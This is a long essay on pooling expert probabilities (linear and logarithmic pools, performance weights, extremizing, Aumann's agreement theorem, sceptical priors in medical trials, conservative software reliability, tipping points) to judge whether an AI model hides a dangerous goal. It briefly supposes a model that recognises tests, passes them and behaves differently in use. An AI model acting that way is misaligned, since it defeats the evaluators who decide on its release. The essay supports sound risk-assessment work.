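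The two pools differ most in how they handle very small probabilities. If the developer says 0.0001% instead of 1%, the linear pool falls only from 10.5% to 10.0%, while the logarithmic pool falls from 4.8% to 0.05%. An answer of exactly 0% makes the logarithmic pool zero regardless of the other answers, which is why Dietrich and List define it only for people who rule nothing out.

Defenders of the logarithmic pool can reply that someone with good grounds for "one in a million" knows a great deal, and that the linear pool discards most of that knowledge. If the developer and a reviewer have equal weights and the reviewer answers 20%, the linear pool cannot fall below 10%, whatever evidence the developer has. But an employee under pressure can give an extremely low probability without any grounds, so a panel that uses the logarithmic pool should at least agree on a minimum permitted answer.

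The choice of pool also depends on how the panel wants to measure accuracy. According to *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022), Neyman and Roughgarden's *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* shows that every proper scoring rule has its own pool, which guarantees the largest possible gain over trusting a randomly chosen expert. For the Brier score this is the linear pool, and for the logarithmic score it is the logarithmic pool. In the example, the logarithmic pool beats the members' average logarithmic score by about 0.068, whether or not the model is dangerous. Someone who cares about the difference between one in a thousand and one in a million has a reason to prefer the logarithmic score, and therefore the logarithmic pool.

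### Pooling before or after the test

The company now runs the sensitive test from the earlier example, where the likelihood ratio is 0.316 for a clean result and 14 for an alarm. The panel can pool the two priors and then update the pooled prior, or let each person update and then pool the posteriors.

| | Before the test | After a clean result | After an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool, pooling first | 10.5% | 3.6% | 62% |
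| Linear pool, updating first | 10.5% | 3.8% | 45% |
| Logarithmic pool, either order | 4.8% | 1.6% | 41% |

For the linear pool, the order of pooling and updating hardly matters after a clean result, but it changes the answer by 17 percentage points after an alarm. This is because the reviewer should have given the alarm a probability of 18% and the developer about 6%. Pooling first has the same effect as updating first and then reweighting each person by the probability they gave the alarm, so the reviewer's weight rises from 50% to 76%. If the panel updates first and then pools, both weights stay at 50%, and the reviewer gets no credit for the better prediction.

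The logarithmic pool gives the same result whether the experts' probabilities are updated on new evidence before or after pooling. Updating multiplies every expert's odds by the same likelihood ratio, and because the pool's weights add up to 1, the pooled odds are multiplied by that ratio exactly once. Statisticians call a rule with this property externally Bayesian. *A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups* (Genest, 1984) proved that, under certain regularity conditions, the logarithmic pool is the only such rule. *Characterization of Externally Bayesian Pooling Operators* (Genest, McConway and Schervish, 1986) described every externally Bayesian rule, including some whose weights depend on the opinions themselves.

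Dietrich and List explain that if the order of updating and pooling matters, someone who controls when a piece of evidence reaches the group can influence the group's answer. Suppose a company has promised to halt a release when the pooled probability of danger exceeds 50%. After an alarm, an official who wants to go ahead would argue for updating first, while one who wants to stop would argue for pooling first, and both could present the calculation as routine.

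A panel can avoid this problem with the linear pool if it commits to pooling once, before the first test, and then updating only the pooled figure. This is a good reason to collect priors early, but the commitment means the panel can't later collect new posteriors from the experts and average them.

External Bayesianity requires everyone to accept the same likelihoods, a condition that matters a great deal in AI safety. The developer and the reviewer may disagree about how sensitive the test is, as Anthropic and METR did, and a clean result can then leave them with posteriors of 0.3% and 19%. The logarithmic pool of those posteriors is 2.7%, but the panel cannot compare this with the result of pooling priors first until it also agrees on one likelihood ratio. A panel that pools only its priors may leave the more important disagreement unresolved.

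### Dividing a danger into parts

The logarithmic pool has a different weakness that appears only when a panel considers more than two possibilities. Suppose a hidden goal could have arisen by accident in training or because someone planted it, but not both. The developer gives these cases 0.9% and 0.1%, and the reviewer gives them 1% and 19%, so their totals for a hidden goal are still 1% and 20%.

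The linear pool gives 0.95% for an accident and 9.55% for a planted goal, which add up to the same 10.5% as before. For the logarithmic pool, the geometric means are:

- accident: √(0.009 × 0.01) = 0.0095
- planted: √(0.001 × 0.19) = 0.0138
- no hidden goal: √(0.99 × 0.80) = 0.8899

Dividing each by their sum gives 1.0% for an accident and 1.5% for a planted goal. The total is 2.5%, about half the 4.8% the pool gave when the same two people were asked only whether a hidden goal exists, even though neither has changed their mind. Splitting a danger in this way can never raise the logarithmic pool's total for that danger, and splitting the harmless outcomes can never lower it. Whoever writes the questionnaire can therefore influence the result by choosing how finely to divide the outcomes.

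The linear pool keeps the total the same because it satisfies marginalization, which means the panel gets the same probability for a broad claim whether it pools the experts' probabilities for each part and then adds the results, or adds up each expert's probabilities first and then pools the totals. Dietrich and List credit Kevin McConway, along with János Aczél and Carl Wagner, with showing in the early 1980s how restrictive this property is. When there are at least three possibilities, the linear pool is the only rule that calculates each claim's probability solely from the probabilities experts gave that claim and also reproduces any opinion they all share.

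The linear pool also needs the same weights for every claim. If a panel sensibly gives a virologist more weight on viruses and a security engineer more weight on hacking, the resulting probabilities may not add up. In the example, suppose the panel relies only on the reviewer for accidents and only on the developer for planted goals, but weights them equally for the total. The parts then sum to 1.1%, while the pooled total is 10.5%.

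Some writers think marginalization is a defect. *Some Problems for Convex Bayesians* (2013) gives the example of a man who asks two political scientists whether Richard Nixon lives in New Jersey or California, and also whether Nixon is an extraterrestrial. Their answers about extraterrestrials may show which of them is worth listening to, but a linear pool with fixed weights doesn't use this information to combine their answers about the address. An AI panel could face a similar problem, since a reviewer who is wildly wrong about something well understood probably deserves less weight on hidden goals.

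No pooling rule meets every reasonable requirement. In another 1984 paper, Genest showed that two appealing requirements for group rationality together lead to a "generally unacceptable consensus" that ignores all opinions but one. In Pennock and Wellman's statement of the result, a rule can satisfy marginalization and external Bayesianity and also respect unanimous opinions only if one person dictates the answer. The alarm in the table above shows roughly why. Marginalization forces the panel to use a linear pool. To give the same answer whether the panel pools before or after updating on a result, a linear pool would have to change its weights whenever the experts had given that result different probabilities. Fixed weights work for every possible result only if one expert has all the weight.

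Researchers disagree about how much this should worry a panel. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) reports that Dennis Lindley, as well as Genest and Zidek in their classic 1986 review *Combining Probability Distributions*, objected to judging pools by these tests. They argued that a pooled probability is nobody's belief, so there is no reason to expect it to behave like one person's. The objection is fair, but a company that acts on the pooled figure will update it and add it to other figures just as it would a belief, so the inconsistencies can still affect a release.

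The impossibility result is less of an obstacle when an evaluation addresses one yes-or-no question. If the panel agrees on the likelihoods, the logarithmic pool gives the same answer whether the experts pool before or after updating on the results, and there are no component hypotheses whose probabilities must be added up. The result is again an obstacle when the panel assesses a list of dangers, which most risk reports contain.

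### Weights that experts earn

Equal weights are easy to defend as fair, but they give a careless expert as much influence as a careful one. Around 1990, Roger Cooke, a mathematician then at Delft University of Technology, developed a method that weights experts by their measured performance. He called it the classical model because it borrows from classical hypothesis testing.

The experts answer the questions of interest along with a set of seed questions, which come from the same field and whose answers the organisers already know or will soon learn. For each quantity, an expert gives a low value that they think the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, a median, and a high value that they think it has a 5% chance of exceeding. If an expert is perfectly calibrated, then over 20 seed questions the truth will on average fall below the low value once, above the high value once, and nine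 times in each of the two intervals between.

The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would, through bad luck, depart from this pattern at least as much as the real expert did. For N seed questions it is approximately

C = P(χ²₃ > 2N × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ))

where χ²₃ is a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom, the pᵢ are the expected shares (0.05, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.05), and the sᵢ are the shares that occurred. Suppose the truth falls outside one expert's range four times in 20, twice at each end, and is evenly split inside it. That expert scores 0.62. Another expert misses eight times, four at each end, and scores 0.006.

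An expert could score well on calibration by giving very wide ranges, so the method also scores information, meaning how concentrated an expert's answers are compared with an even spread over all plausible values. Each expert's weight is proportional to calibration times information, and drops to zero if calibration falls below a cut-off. The organisers then use these weights in a linear pool. Information scores rarely differ by more than a factor of a few, so the expert with eight misses can't make up for a calibration score about a hundred times lower. In practice, one or two people often end up with most of the weight.

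Weights chosen to do well on the seed questions will do well on those same questions, so a fair test has to set the weights on some questions and score the pool on others. Robert Clemen did this in 2008 by leaving out one question at a time, and found that performance weights had no clear advantage over equal weights. In 2017, Abigail Colson and Cooke examined 33 professional studies from 2006 to 2015, using 80% of each study's seed questions to set the weights. On a measure that multiplies calibration by information, performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies, because they were about twice as informative, though somewhat less well calibrated. The extra information is a real advantage, but a company worried about rare disasters might reasonably prefer the vaguer, better calibrated answer that equal weights give.

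For AI risk, the hard part is finding seed questions. Unpublished evaluation results are the obvious source. Organisers could ask how many participants in a laboratory trial will finish, or how many planted behaviours an auditor will find in a set of models. These questions have numerical answers that arrive quickly, though the developer's staff may already have seen some of the answers. Such questions would make good seeds for questions about uplift.

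They are much weaker seeds for questions about hidden goals. Cooke's method assumes that people who do well on the seed questions will also do well on the questions of interest. But on an insensitive test, the developer and the reviewer make almost the same forecast, so they would get almost the same weight. Better seeds would be past models known to have had, or not had, dangerous goals of their own, but nobody has a list of those.

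### Shared and separate evidence

All the pools so far give a probability between the panel's lowest and highest. Satopää's title calls this kind of averaging inefficient. Dietrich and List show why with a panel of climate experts who all give an event a probability of 90%. If each expert started from a much lower figure and reached 90% through their own private evidence, the group has more evidence than any member, so its probability should be above 90%.

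One correction for this is extremizing, which pushes an average towards 0 or 1. A common version raises the pooled odds to a power *a* greater than 1. *Aggregating forecasts* describes a study that fitted *a* to past forecasts and put the best value between 1.161 and 3.921. For the developer and reviewer, whose pooled odds are 0.0503, the low end of that range gives a probability of 3.0%, and the high end gives 0.0008%, or about one in 124,000. Researchers can find out which value works for questions that have resolved, but not for hypotheses about hidden goals, where a value borrowed from other forecasts would affect the pooled probability more than either expert's judgment.

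The direction of the push can be wrong too. Raising odds to a power moves every probability away from 50%, but what matters is where the experts started. Suppose two reviewers began with the same odds o₀, then each saw separate evidence, independent given the truth, and reached odds o₁ and o₂. Combining all the evidence gives

o = o₁ × o₂ / o₀

Dietrich and List call the general form of this rule multiplicative pooling. The division prevents the panel from counting the shared starting point twice. If both reviewers now say 20%, the right answer could be almost anything:

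| Where both reviewers started | If their evidence was separate | If they saw the same evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 54% | 20% |
| 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 50% | 6% | 20% |

If two reviewers each rose from 5% to 20% for separate reasons, their combined probability should be 54%, but ordinary extremizing would have lowered it below 20%. If both rose because they read the same incident report, multiplying their updates would count that report twice, and the correct combined probability is 20%. We can't tell from the probabilities alone which case applies.

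Developers and reviewers usually share only some of their evidence. Both have read the published test results, but the developer has internal records and the reviewer may have run separate tests. Dietrich and List note that partial overlap needs a more complicated rule, and that simple multiplication fails when the private evidence is correlated. *Optimal Linear Opinion Pools* derives the best pool for a group with a common prior and separate data, and the best linear weights for some problems in which the data are related. A common prior is a large assumption, though. Robert Aumann also needed it for his theorem that rational people can't knowingly disagree.

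The practical remedy is to share evidence before pooling. After a panel has circulated its reasons and revised its answers, as in Delphi or IDEA, its members share most of the evidence, so a plain average makes sense and extremizing would count that evidence twice. If confidentiality prevents the developer from sharing its records, the panel should at least ask each expert to list what their answer relies on.

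A more thorough approach is to treat the experts' answers as evidence in their own right. Peter Morris introduced this idea in 1974, and Lindley later developed it under the name supra-Bayesian. A decision-maker has a prior of their own and asks how likely these particular answers would be if the hypothesis were true, and how likely if it were false:

P(H | q₁, …, qₙ) ∝ P(q₁, …, qₙ | H) × P(H)

Here the q's are the experts' stated probabilities. Suppose a safety official's own prior is 5%. She thinks this reviewer would say 20% for half of all dangerous models and a tenth of harmless ones, a likelihood ratio of 5, which raises her probability to 21%. She thinks the developer would say 1% for six in ten dangerous models and nine in ten harmless ones, a ratio of two-thirds, which lowers it to 15%. If the reviewer says 20% about every model, the answer carries no information and she should ignore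 it, but none of the averaging rules can distinguish that case from the first.

Her calculation multiplied the two ratios, which is valid only if the two answers are independent given the truth. She has to judge how likely the two answers are together if the reviewer relies mostly on documents from the developer. This becomes very demanding with ten experts. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) describes Bayesian pooling as hard to apply and, in the general case, computationally intractable. Baccelli and Stewart, in *Support for Geometric Pooling*, found conditions under which Bayesian pooling gives the same answer as the logarithmic pool, but they call those conditions restrictive.

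Someone must also decide whose prior to use. Dietrich and List doubt that a group could agree on such a rich model, and in a dispute between a developer and its reviewer, the choice of official might determine the outcome. The approach is probably more useful as a check on simpler rules. Before averaging, a panel can ask whether each expert's answer would have been different if the AI model were dangerous.

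### One survey, several estimates

These choices have already changed a published estimate of AI risk. *'Dissolving' AI Risk* estimates the probability that an out-of-control AI causes a catastrophe, assuming that someone builds artificial general intelligence. Bates, a health economist who posts as Froolow, wrote it for a contest for arguments that might change the views of the Future Fund, a philanthropic organisation. The fund's central estimate was 15%, and it would treat a move below 7% or above 35% as a major change.

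Bates used a model by Joe Carlsmith in which catastrophe requires several things to happen in sequence, such as developers finding it hard to align the system and people failing to contain it. In a survey, 42 readers of three online forums gave a probability for each of six steps. A simulation then picked one person's answer at random for each step, multiplied the six answers, and repeated this 5,000 times.

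The geometric mean of the odds across the 5,000 results was 1.6%, which became the essay's headline figure, while the arithmetic mean was 9.65%. Only the 1.6% figure would have been a major change by the fund's standard.

Several readers objected to the geometric mean. In 7.6% of the simulations, the risk was above 35%. If the simulations represent worlds we might be living in, those cases alone contribute at least 0.076 × 0.35, or 2.7%, so the overall probability can't be 1.6%. One reader, who worked for the foundation behind the contest but wrote in a personal capacity, gave the example of a bet that you win if two coins both land heads. One coin is fair, and the other lands heads either 2% or 98% of the time, with equal probability. Your chance of winning is either 1% or 49%, and the correct betting probability is the arithmetic mean, 25%. The geometric mean of the odds gives about 9%,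 which would lead you to refuse a good bet.

Bates replied that the geometric mean was a reasonable default for combining forecasts, though only weakly preferred, and that the spread of results mattered more than any average. About half the simulated risks were below 3%, while about one in twenty were 50% or higher. Bates compared this to a house that seems to have a 10% chance of fire each year, until a builder explains that the risk is 50% if a certain bad electrician did the wiring and 1% if not. It would then be worth finding out who did the wiring. Until the owner finds out, though, the price worth paying for insurance still depends on the arithmetic mean.

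The objectors seem right about the 1.6%. Bates presented the simulations as possible worlds, and probabilities across possible worlds combine by arithmetic mean. The case for a geometric mean is stronger when the numbers are different people's opinions about the same world. The reader with the coins proposed taking a geometric mean of the experts' answers to each step, then an arithmetic mean over whatever uncertainty remains.

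Another objection was to mixing experts' answers at random. A reader imagined two experts, one who gives every step a probability of 10% and one who gives every step 99%. Their overall probabilities are one in a million and 94%, with a mean of 47%. If a simulation mixes their answers step by step, the mean falls to 2.6%, because most combinations contain several low answers. Mixing assumes that an expert who is right about one step is no more likely to be right about the next. SaferAI's researchers avoid this in their simulations by keeping each expert's answers together.

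It also makes a supposed flaw of the linear pool look less serious. Pennock and Wellman show that even if two experts each consider two events independent, the linear pool of their opinions generally makes the events dependent. That dependence is reasonable here, because learning that the pessimist was right about the first step should make the pessimist more credible about the second.

In reply to a similar question, Bates calculated both means with each respondent's answers kept together:

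| | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of the odds |
|---|---|---|
| Answers mixed across respondents | 9.65% | 1.6% |
| Each respondent's answers kept together | 17.3% | 2.3% |

Bates judged that the effect of mixing was too small to invalidate the method. Mixing has less effect than changing the mean, but it still nearly halves the arithmetic figure.

Extreme answers also affected the result. Bates had already replaced answers of 0% and 100% with 1% and 99%, since the odds calculation can't handle certainty. Dropping the highest and lowest tenth of the answers to each question, as a reader suggested, raised the geometric mean from 1.6% to about 7%, so a few very confident optimists had produced much of the headline result. Multiplying together the typical answers to each step, which is how Bates thought most people had been doing the calculation, gave 18.7%.

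The same 42 people's answers can produce figures from 1.6% to 18.7%, depending on steps that most readers of a risk report would never notice. Advocates of pooling can fairly say that this is why the rule should be explicit. The panel also has to set the rule before anyone submits a probability, because someone who has seen the answers can choose the rule that gives the figure they want. The rule has to specify which mean to use, how to weight the experts, how to treat extreme answers, and whether to pool before or after updating.

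## The case for keeping differing priors apart

A linear pool of the developer's 1% and the reviewer's 20% gives 10.5%, a figure that neither of them believes. This does little harm if they have made different guesses at the same quantity, but more if they hold different theories. For example, if the developer thinks the company's training method almost never produces hidden goals and the reviewer thinks it often does, neither theory implies 10.5%.

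The company then releases ten models trained with the same method. Someone who gives each model an independent 10.5% chance of danger will calculate a 67% chance that at least one of the ten is dangerous. The chance is about 10% under the developer's theory and about 89% under the reviewer's. A person who gives the two theories equal weight should therefore answer 49%, so averaging too early adds 18 percentage points. It also hides the fact that a decision-maker most needs to see, which is that nearly all the disagreement comes from one question about training that research might answer.

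Defenders of pooling can avoid this error by running the calculation under each theory and averaging only at the end. But this method keeps the priors apart during the calculation, which is when pooling them would cause the error.

### Rival theories in climate science

David Keith, a climate and energy researcher, made the classic version of this objection in a 1996 essay in the journal Climatic Change. He argued that analysts should rarely combine the judgments of experts who disagree about how a system works, because the fraction of experts who hold a theory is not the probability that the theory is true.

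A year earlier, Keith and M. Granger Morgan had published interviews with 16 American climate scientists about how much the planet would warm if carbon dioxide doubled. Most gave best estimates between about 2°C and 4°C, but one was nearly certain that the warming would be only a few tenths of a degree. An equal-weight average of the 16 answers has a large hump around 3°C and a small one near zero, which contains about 6% of the probability. None of the scientists held this two-humped view. The 6% is one scientist's share of the weight, and it would have almost doubled if Morgan and Keith had interviewed a second scientist with the same opinion.

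In a 2014 paper on the use and abuse of elicitation, Morgan advised running the analysis separately with each expert's judgments to see whether the conclusion changes. Combining their judgments is harmless if the conclusion stays the same, but if it changes, the decision-makers should know. *Four Common Simplifications of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis do not hold*, a study of river restoration, similarly suggests that large differences between experts may reveal schools of thought, which analysts may do best to examine separately.

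In climate science, the closest example to an AI's hidden goal is the possible collapse of the Atlantic currents that warm Europe. Kirsten Zickfeld, Morgan and others interviewed 12 scientists about it in the 2000s. Assuming 4°C of warming by 2100, three put the probability of triggering a collapse above 40%, while others put it close to zero. A government that saw only the average would not learn that some specialists thought triggering a collapse was about as likely as not.

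Separate answers can also reveal agreement. For *Expert judgments about transient climate response to alternative future trajectories* (2010), Zickfeld, Morgan and colleagues interviewed 14 climate scientists, all of whom ranked the effect of clouds as the largest source of their uncertainty about future temperatures. This agreement identified a research priority that a pooled temperature estimate would not have shown. Morgan's *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation* warns against treating elicitation as a cheap alternative to doing the science. An AI panel could follow the climate study's example by asking each member which unknown fact about the model would move their estimate most.

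### Different information or different priors

Two people can arrive at estimates of 1% and 20% in very different ways. Suppose a developer and a reviewer both started at 5%. The developer then read internal training records that lowered the estimate to 1%, while the reviewer ran separate tests that raised it to 20%. If their evidence is independent, sharing it should bring both to about 4.6%. If instead they had already read all the same documents and still answered 1% and 20%, exchanging documents again would not change either estimate.

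Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, showed that if two people have the same prior, and their posteriors for a claim are common knowledge, those posteriors must be equal. Common knowledge means that both people know the posteriors, each knows that the other knows them, each knows that the other knows that, and so on without end.

The proof averages each person's posterior over every situation that remains open at any level of "she thinks that he thinks". If the first person's posterior is common knowledge, it is the same in all these situations, so it equals its average. The same is true of the second person's posterior. Because the two people share a prior, both averages equal the probability of the claim across those situations, so the two posteriors must match.

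Aumann illustrates this with a coin of unknown bias. Two people start by treating every bias as equally likely. Each privately tosses the coin once, and one sees heads and the other tails. Their probabilities for heads on the next toss are then 2/3 and 1/3. When they announce these figures, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2. If each might have made any number of tosses, a single announcement reveals less, since 2/3 could come from one head in one toss or three heads in four. They may then have to announce revised figures several times before they agree.

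Two people who know each other's figures won't necessarily agree. Suppose there are four equally likely states of the world, and a claim is true in states 1 and 4. One person can tell only whether the state is among the first two or the last two. The other can tell only whether it is state 4. In state 1, the first person gives the claim a probability of 1/2 and the second gives it 1/3. Each knows the other's figure, but the second person can't rule out state 3, in which the first wouldn't know the second's figure. So they can go on disagreeing. A developer and a reviewer who each publish one number have not met Aumann's condition for agreement either.

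The theorem also assumes a common prior. The economist John Harsanyi had argued that people who have always received the same information have no rational basis for different probabilities. Aumann thought his result might be evidence against this view, because people who respect each other do disagree. But he added that they may suspect each other of systematic bias. He concluded that reconciling probabilities makes sense as an indirect exchange of information, but not if the differences in the priors are "innate". Stephen Morris (1995) asked why economists accept that people have personal preferences but resist truly personal probabilities.

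### What a prior implies about its origins

The economist Robin Hanson has a different argument against innate differences. If someone learned that an experimenter had altered their brain to make them believe that fleas sing, they would have good reason to drop the belief. Hanson (2006), in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, extends this reasoning to every prior. He imagines each person before they know which prior they or anyone else will receive. At that point they hold a "pre-prior", which covers both the facts of the world and the process that hands out priors. Hanson requires the two to be consistent:

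qᵢ(E | p₁, …, pₙ) = pᵢ(E)

Here qᵢ is person i's pre-prior, the p's are the priors that everyone received, and E is any event. The right-hand side contains only person i's own prior, so once person i knows that prior, the other priors provide no further information about E. Each person must therefore believe that their own prior tracks the truth and that other people's priors track it only to the extent that those priors vary with their own.

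Hanson applies this to two astronomers who have the same data but disagree about whether the universe is finite. Neither can consistently think that nature was equally likely to have swapped their priors whatever the size of the universe. But ordinary explanations of temperament, such as genes, treat both astronomers alike. If they agree about where their priors came from, they should have the same prior.

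An AI researcher can ask themselves a similar question. Suppose a developer's employee thinks she would have been as worried as the reviewer if a friend had recruited her to the reviewer's organisation instead. If she also thinks that the accident of where she was recruited is unrelated to whether models have hidden goals, she has little reason to trust her own prior over the reviewer's.

The argument has less force against the priors in an AI evaluation. Experts form those priors before one particular test, but after years of experience. In Hanson's framework, differences in experience count as differences in information, and only what remains counts as a difference in priors. An engineer who has deliberately tried to make a model misaligned and failed has evidence, even if she can't convey all of it in a meeting. A critic can also reject the consistency condition, because every belief comes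 from some process that its holder didn't choose, and nobody can step outside all of those processes. Even someone who accepts the condition learns only that the two priors should match, not whether they should match at 1%, at 20% or in between. The condition is therefore a reason for humility, but it can't justify any particular pooling rule.

It does suggest a useful exercise: each side writes down where its prior came from and why that source should be reliable. In *Rationality Requires Common Priors*, Hanson also describes a test for any disagreement that remains. Suppose a reviewer tells a developer, "After you've considered all this, I expect your estimate will still be lower than mine." If the two had common priors and reasoned well, the developer would take the warning into account, and the reviewer could no longer expect the developer's estimate to be higher or lower than the reviewer's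 own. A reviewer who keeps making this prediction correctly has found either a difference in priors or a failure to update.

### Whether developers and reviewers meet the conditions

Developers and reviewers don't meet Aumann's conditions. Their posteriors are rarely common knowledge. Anthropic, for example, describes the probability of dangerous goals as "very low", and a reader can't infer the evidence behind that phrase as Aumann's coin-tossers could from a probability of 2/3. Aumann's example also requires each person to trust the other's announcement. A reviewer has reason to be cautious about a company that profits from a release, and the company may suspect that its critics chose their work because they were already worried.

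In *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, Lederman identifies further assumptions that Aumann's proof uses but his theorem doesn't state. These include common knowledge of which prior the two people share and common knowledge that each updates by the standard Bayesian rule. A developer and a reviewer can't be sure that either assumption holds.

Some disagreement between experts comes from having different information, and better access should reduce it. But METR still disagreed with Anthropic about an early-warning threshold after seeing extensive non-public data. This may reflect a difference in judgment, although one review can't show how large that difference is.

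The difference between two people's priors may concern the test more than the danger. Aumann's prior covers everything uncertain, including how likely a dangerous model is to pass. Two people who both put the probability of danger at 5% before the test still have different priors in his sense if they disagree about the test's sensitivity. METR's main dispute with Anthropic over Claude Opus 4.6 was of this kind, and keeping only their probabilities of danger separate would have missed it.

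### Sceptical and enthusiastic priors in medicine

*Bayesian Approaches to Randomized Trials* (Spiegelhalter, Freedman and Parmar, 1994) recommends analysing a medical trial's data under a "community of priors", so that the results are useful to readers who start with different beliefs. The community includes a sceptical prior, centred on no benefit, and an enthusiastic prior, centred on the benefit that the trial's designers hoped for. Investigators stop a trial with good results only if the data would convince a sceptic, and stop one that shows little effect only if the data would convince an enthusiast.

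One of their examples is a trial of two drugs, levamisole and fluorouracil, given together after surgery for bowel cancer. The statisticians measured benefit on a logarithmic scale, where 0 means no effect and 0.29 means a cut of about a quarter in the death rate, enough to justify the side effects. Their formula treats a prior as if it came from an earlier imaginary trial:

posterior mean = (n₀ × prior mean + m × observed effect) / (n₀ + m)

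Here m is the number of deaths in the real trial and n₀ is the number in the imaginary one. The sceptical prior had a mean of 0 and only a 5% chance of a benefit above 0.30, which makes it as informative as a trial with 120 deaths (n₀ = 120). The enthusiastic prior had the same n₀ but a mean of 0.30. The observed effect in the real trial was 0.40 after 192 deaths (m = 192), so the posterior mean is 0.25 under the sceptical prior and 0.36 under the enthusiastic one.

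Both the sceptic and the enthusiast are then at least 98% sure that the drugs do some good. But the sceptic gives only a 35% probability that the benefit is large enough to be worthwhile, compared with 74% for the enthusiast. Spiegelhalter and colleagues suggested that the trial might reasonably have continued, since a reasonable sceptic was not yet persuaded of a worthwhile benefit. A single posterior would have made this remaining disagreement much harder to see.

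By the same calculation, the virology trial by Hong and colleagues should not have moved either a worried or a sceptical reader far. Only nine novices in the trial finished the core tasks, four of them with language models. Suppose the worried reader's best guess was that the models double the odds of finishing, with a 5% chance that they don't help, and the sceptical reader was equally confident in a best guess of no effect. By the usual normal approximation, which is rough with so few successes, the worried reader's probability that the models help falls from 95% to 89%, and the sceptic's falls from 50% to 43%.

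Spiegelhalter and colleagues accepted some pooling. Before a trial of radiotherapy for head and neck cancer, nine clinicians gave their expectations, and the opinions of two of them didn't overlap at all. The statisticians still averaged all nine because they wanted a typical participating clinician's view to help design the trial. The average gave a 45% probability that the benefit would be too small to justify the treatment and a 40% probability that it would be large enough. They took this as grounds for assigning patients at random. But part of that apparent uncertainty was disagreement among the clinicians, some of whom were fairly confident.

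Investigators can also invent a sceptic instead of interviewing one. Kass and Greenhouse (1989), in *Comment*, studied a trial of ECMO, a machine that oxygenates blood outside the body, in newborns with failing lungs. In the first stage, all nine babies on ECMO survived, as did six of the ten on standard care. Kass and Greenhouse described a "cautious reasonable skeptic" who initially preferred neither treatment, and tried 84 priors that such a person might hold. Under the priors they thought most suitable, the probability that ECMO was better rose from 50% to about 95%. They then tried a sceptic who began 75% sure that ECMO was worse. Even in the least favourable case they reported for this person, the probability that ECMO was better was 67% after taking the data into account.

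They judged the evidence "by no means overwhelming" but probably enough to stop assigning babies at random. They also admitted that the choice of priors was somewhat arbitrary and was the responsibility of the investigators and the planning board.

### Reporting a range of posteriors

ECMO was still controversial for adults three decades later. In a trial of 249 patients with severe lung failure, 35% of those who received it early died within 60 days, compared with 46% of the rest. The difference was not statistically significant. One editorial concluded that routine use was no better than keeping ECMO as a rescue treatment, while another concluded that it probably had some benefit. Goligher, Tomlinson and colleagues (2018), in *Extracorporeal Membrane Oxygenation for Severe Acute Respiratory Distress Syndrome*, reanalysed the data under a range of priors.

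| Prior | Probability that early ECMO reduces deaths | Probability that it reduces them by more than a third |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly sceptical | 88% | 0% |
| Minimally informative | 96% | 18% |
| Moderately enthusiastic | 99% | 8% |
| Derived from earlier studies | 99% | 48% |

Readers with any of these priors should think that early ECMO probably saves lives, but they need to settle their differences before claiming a very large benefit. The moderate enthusiast thinks a large benefit is less likely than someone with almost no prior opinion does, because the enthusiast was already confident that the effect was moderate.

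Goligher and colleagues chose these priors after the trial had ended and did not register the analysis in advance. The range would be more convincing if sceptics and enthusiasts had committed to their priors beforehand, as an AI panel could. *Bayesian methods in HTA*, a British review of health technology assessment, describes the Bayesian method as a way of turning initial opinions into final ones, with no single correct answer. It also asks analysts to state the evidence behind any prior they want others to take seriously.

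### Worst-case priors in software safety

Software engineers use conservative Bayesian inference when an assessor can justify only part of a prior. The assessor may want to estimate how often a program, such as one that shuts down a reactor, will fail when needed. A full prior would assign a probability to every possible failure rate, which is more than most evidence supports. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) explains that the method requires only a partial description of the prior. The assessor considers every prior that fits the description and reports the result that least supports the claim of safety.

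Suppose an assessor is 80% confident that a program fails at most once in 10,000 uses, and has no further opinion. The program then runs 3,000 times without failing. The assessor wants to claim that it fails at most once in 1,000 uses. If the runs are independent, the lowest confidence that any suitable prior allows is

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ]

where θ is 0.80, ε is 1/10,000, b is 1/1,000 and n is 3,000. The worst prior puts the whole 80% at exactly one failure in 10,000, so that a good program gets as little credit as possible for surviving. It puts the other 20% just above one in 1,000, where a bad program would survive most easily. The answer is about 98%. If the assessor had started with only 50% confidence, it would be about 94%.

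*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) explains that the worst case gets closer to the ordinary Bayesian answer as assessors specify more of the prior. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) applies the approach to tests whose outcomes may be related, and connects it with robust Bayesian analysis, which studies how much conclusions depend on assumptions.

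A developer and a reviewer could use the method without agreeing on a full prior, as long as both accept a partial statement such as "at least 50% confident that the model does this less than once in 10,000 requests". The method suits failures that occur at a steady rate, such as harmful answers to ordinary questions. It works badly for hidden goals because the calculation assumes that tests resemble use, and a model that recognises tests could pass 3,000 of them and still behave differently in use. Choosing a conservative prior doesn't correct for this.

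### The tipping point

For a yes-or-no hypothesis there is a simpler method. Instead of asking what everyone's prior is, a panel can calculate how high a prior would have to be to change the decision. Suppose a company will release a model only if the probability of danger is no more than 1% after testing. Dividing the odds at this limit by the likelihood ratio gives the highest acceptable prior odds:

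highest prior odds = (limit / (1 − limit)) / likelihood ratio

The sensitive test in the earlier example had a likelihood ratio of 0.316 for a clean result. The 1% limit corresponds to odds of 0.0101, so a clean result brings prior odds of 0.0101/0.316 = 0.032, or a probability of about 3.1%, down to the limit. After a clean result, each person should accept the release if their prior was below about 3.1% and object if it was higher.

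The developer, at 1%, accepts it and the reviewer, at 20%, objects. But the developer's prior was already within the limit, so the test changed neither person's decision. A clean result changes the decision only for people whose priors were between 1% and 3.1%. The width of that range is a good measure of how persuasive a clean result is, and the company can calculate it before running the test.

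The band depends heavily on how often a dangerous model would pass. If a harmless model passes with probability 0.95, as before, the tipping points are:

| Chance that a dangerous model passes | Likelihood ratio of a clean result | Highest prior that accepts release |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.105 | 8.8% |
| 30% | 0.316 | 3.1% |
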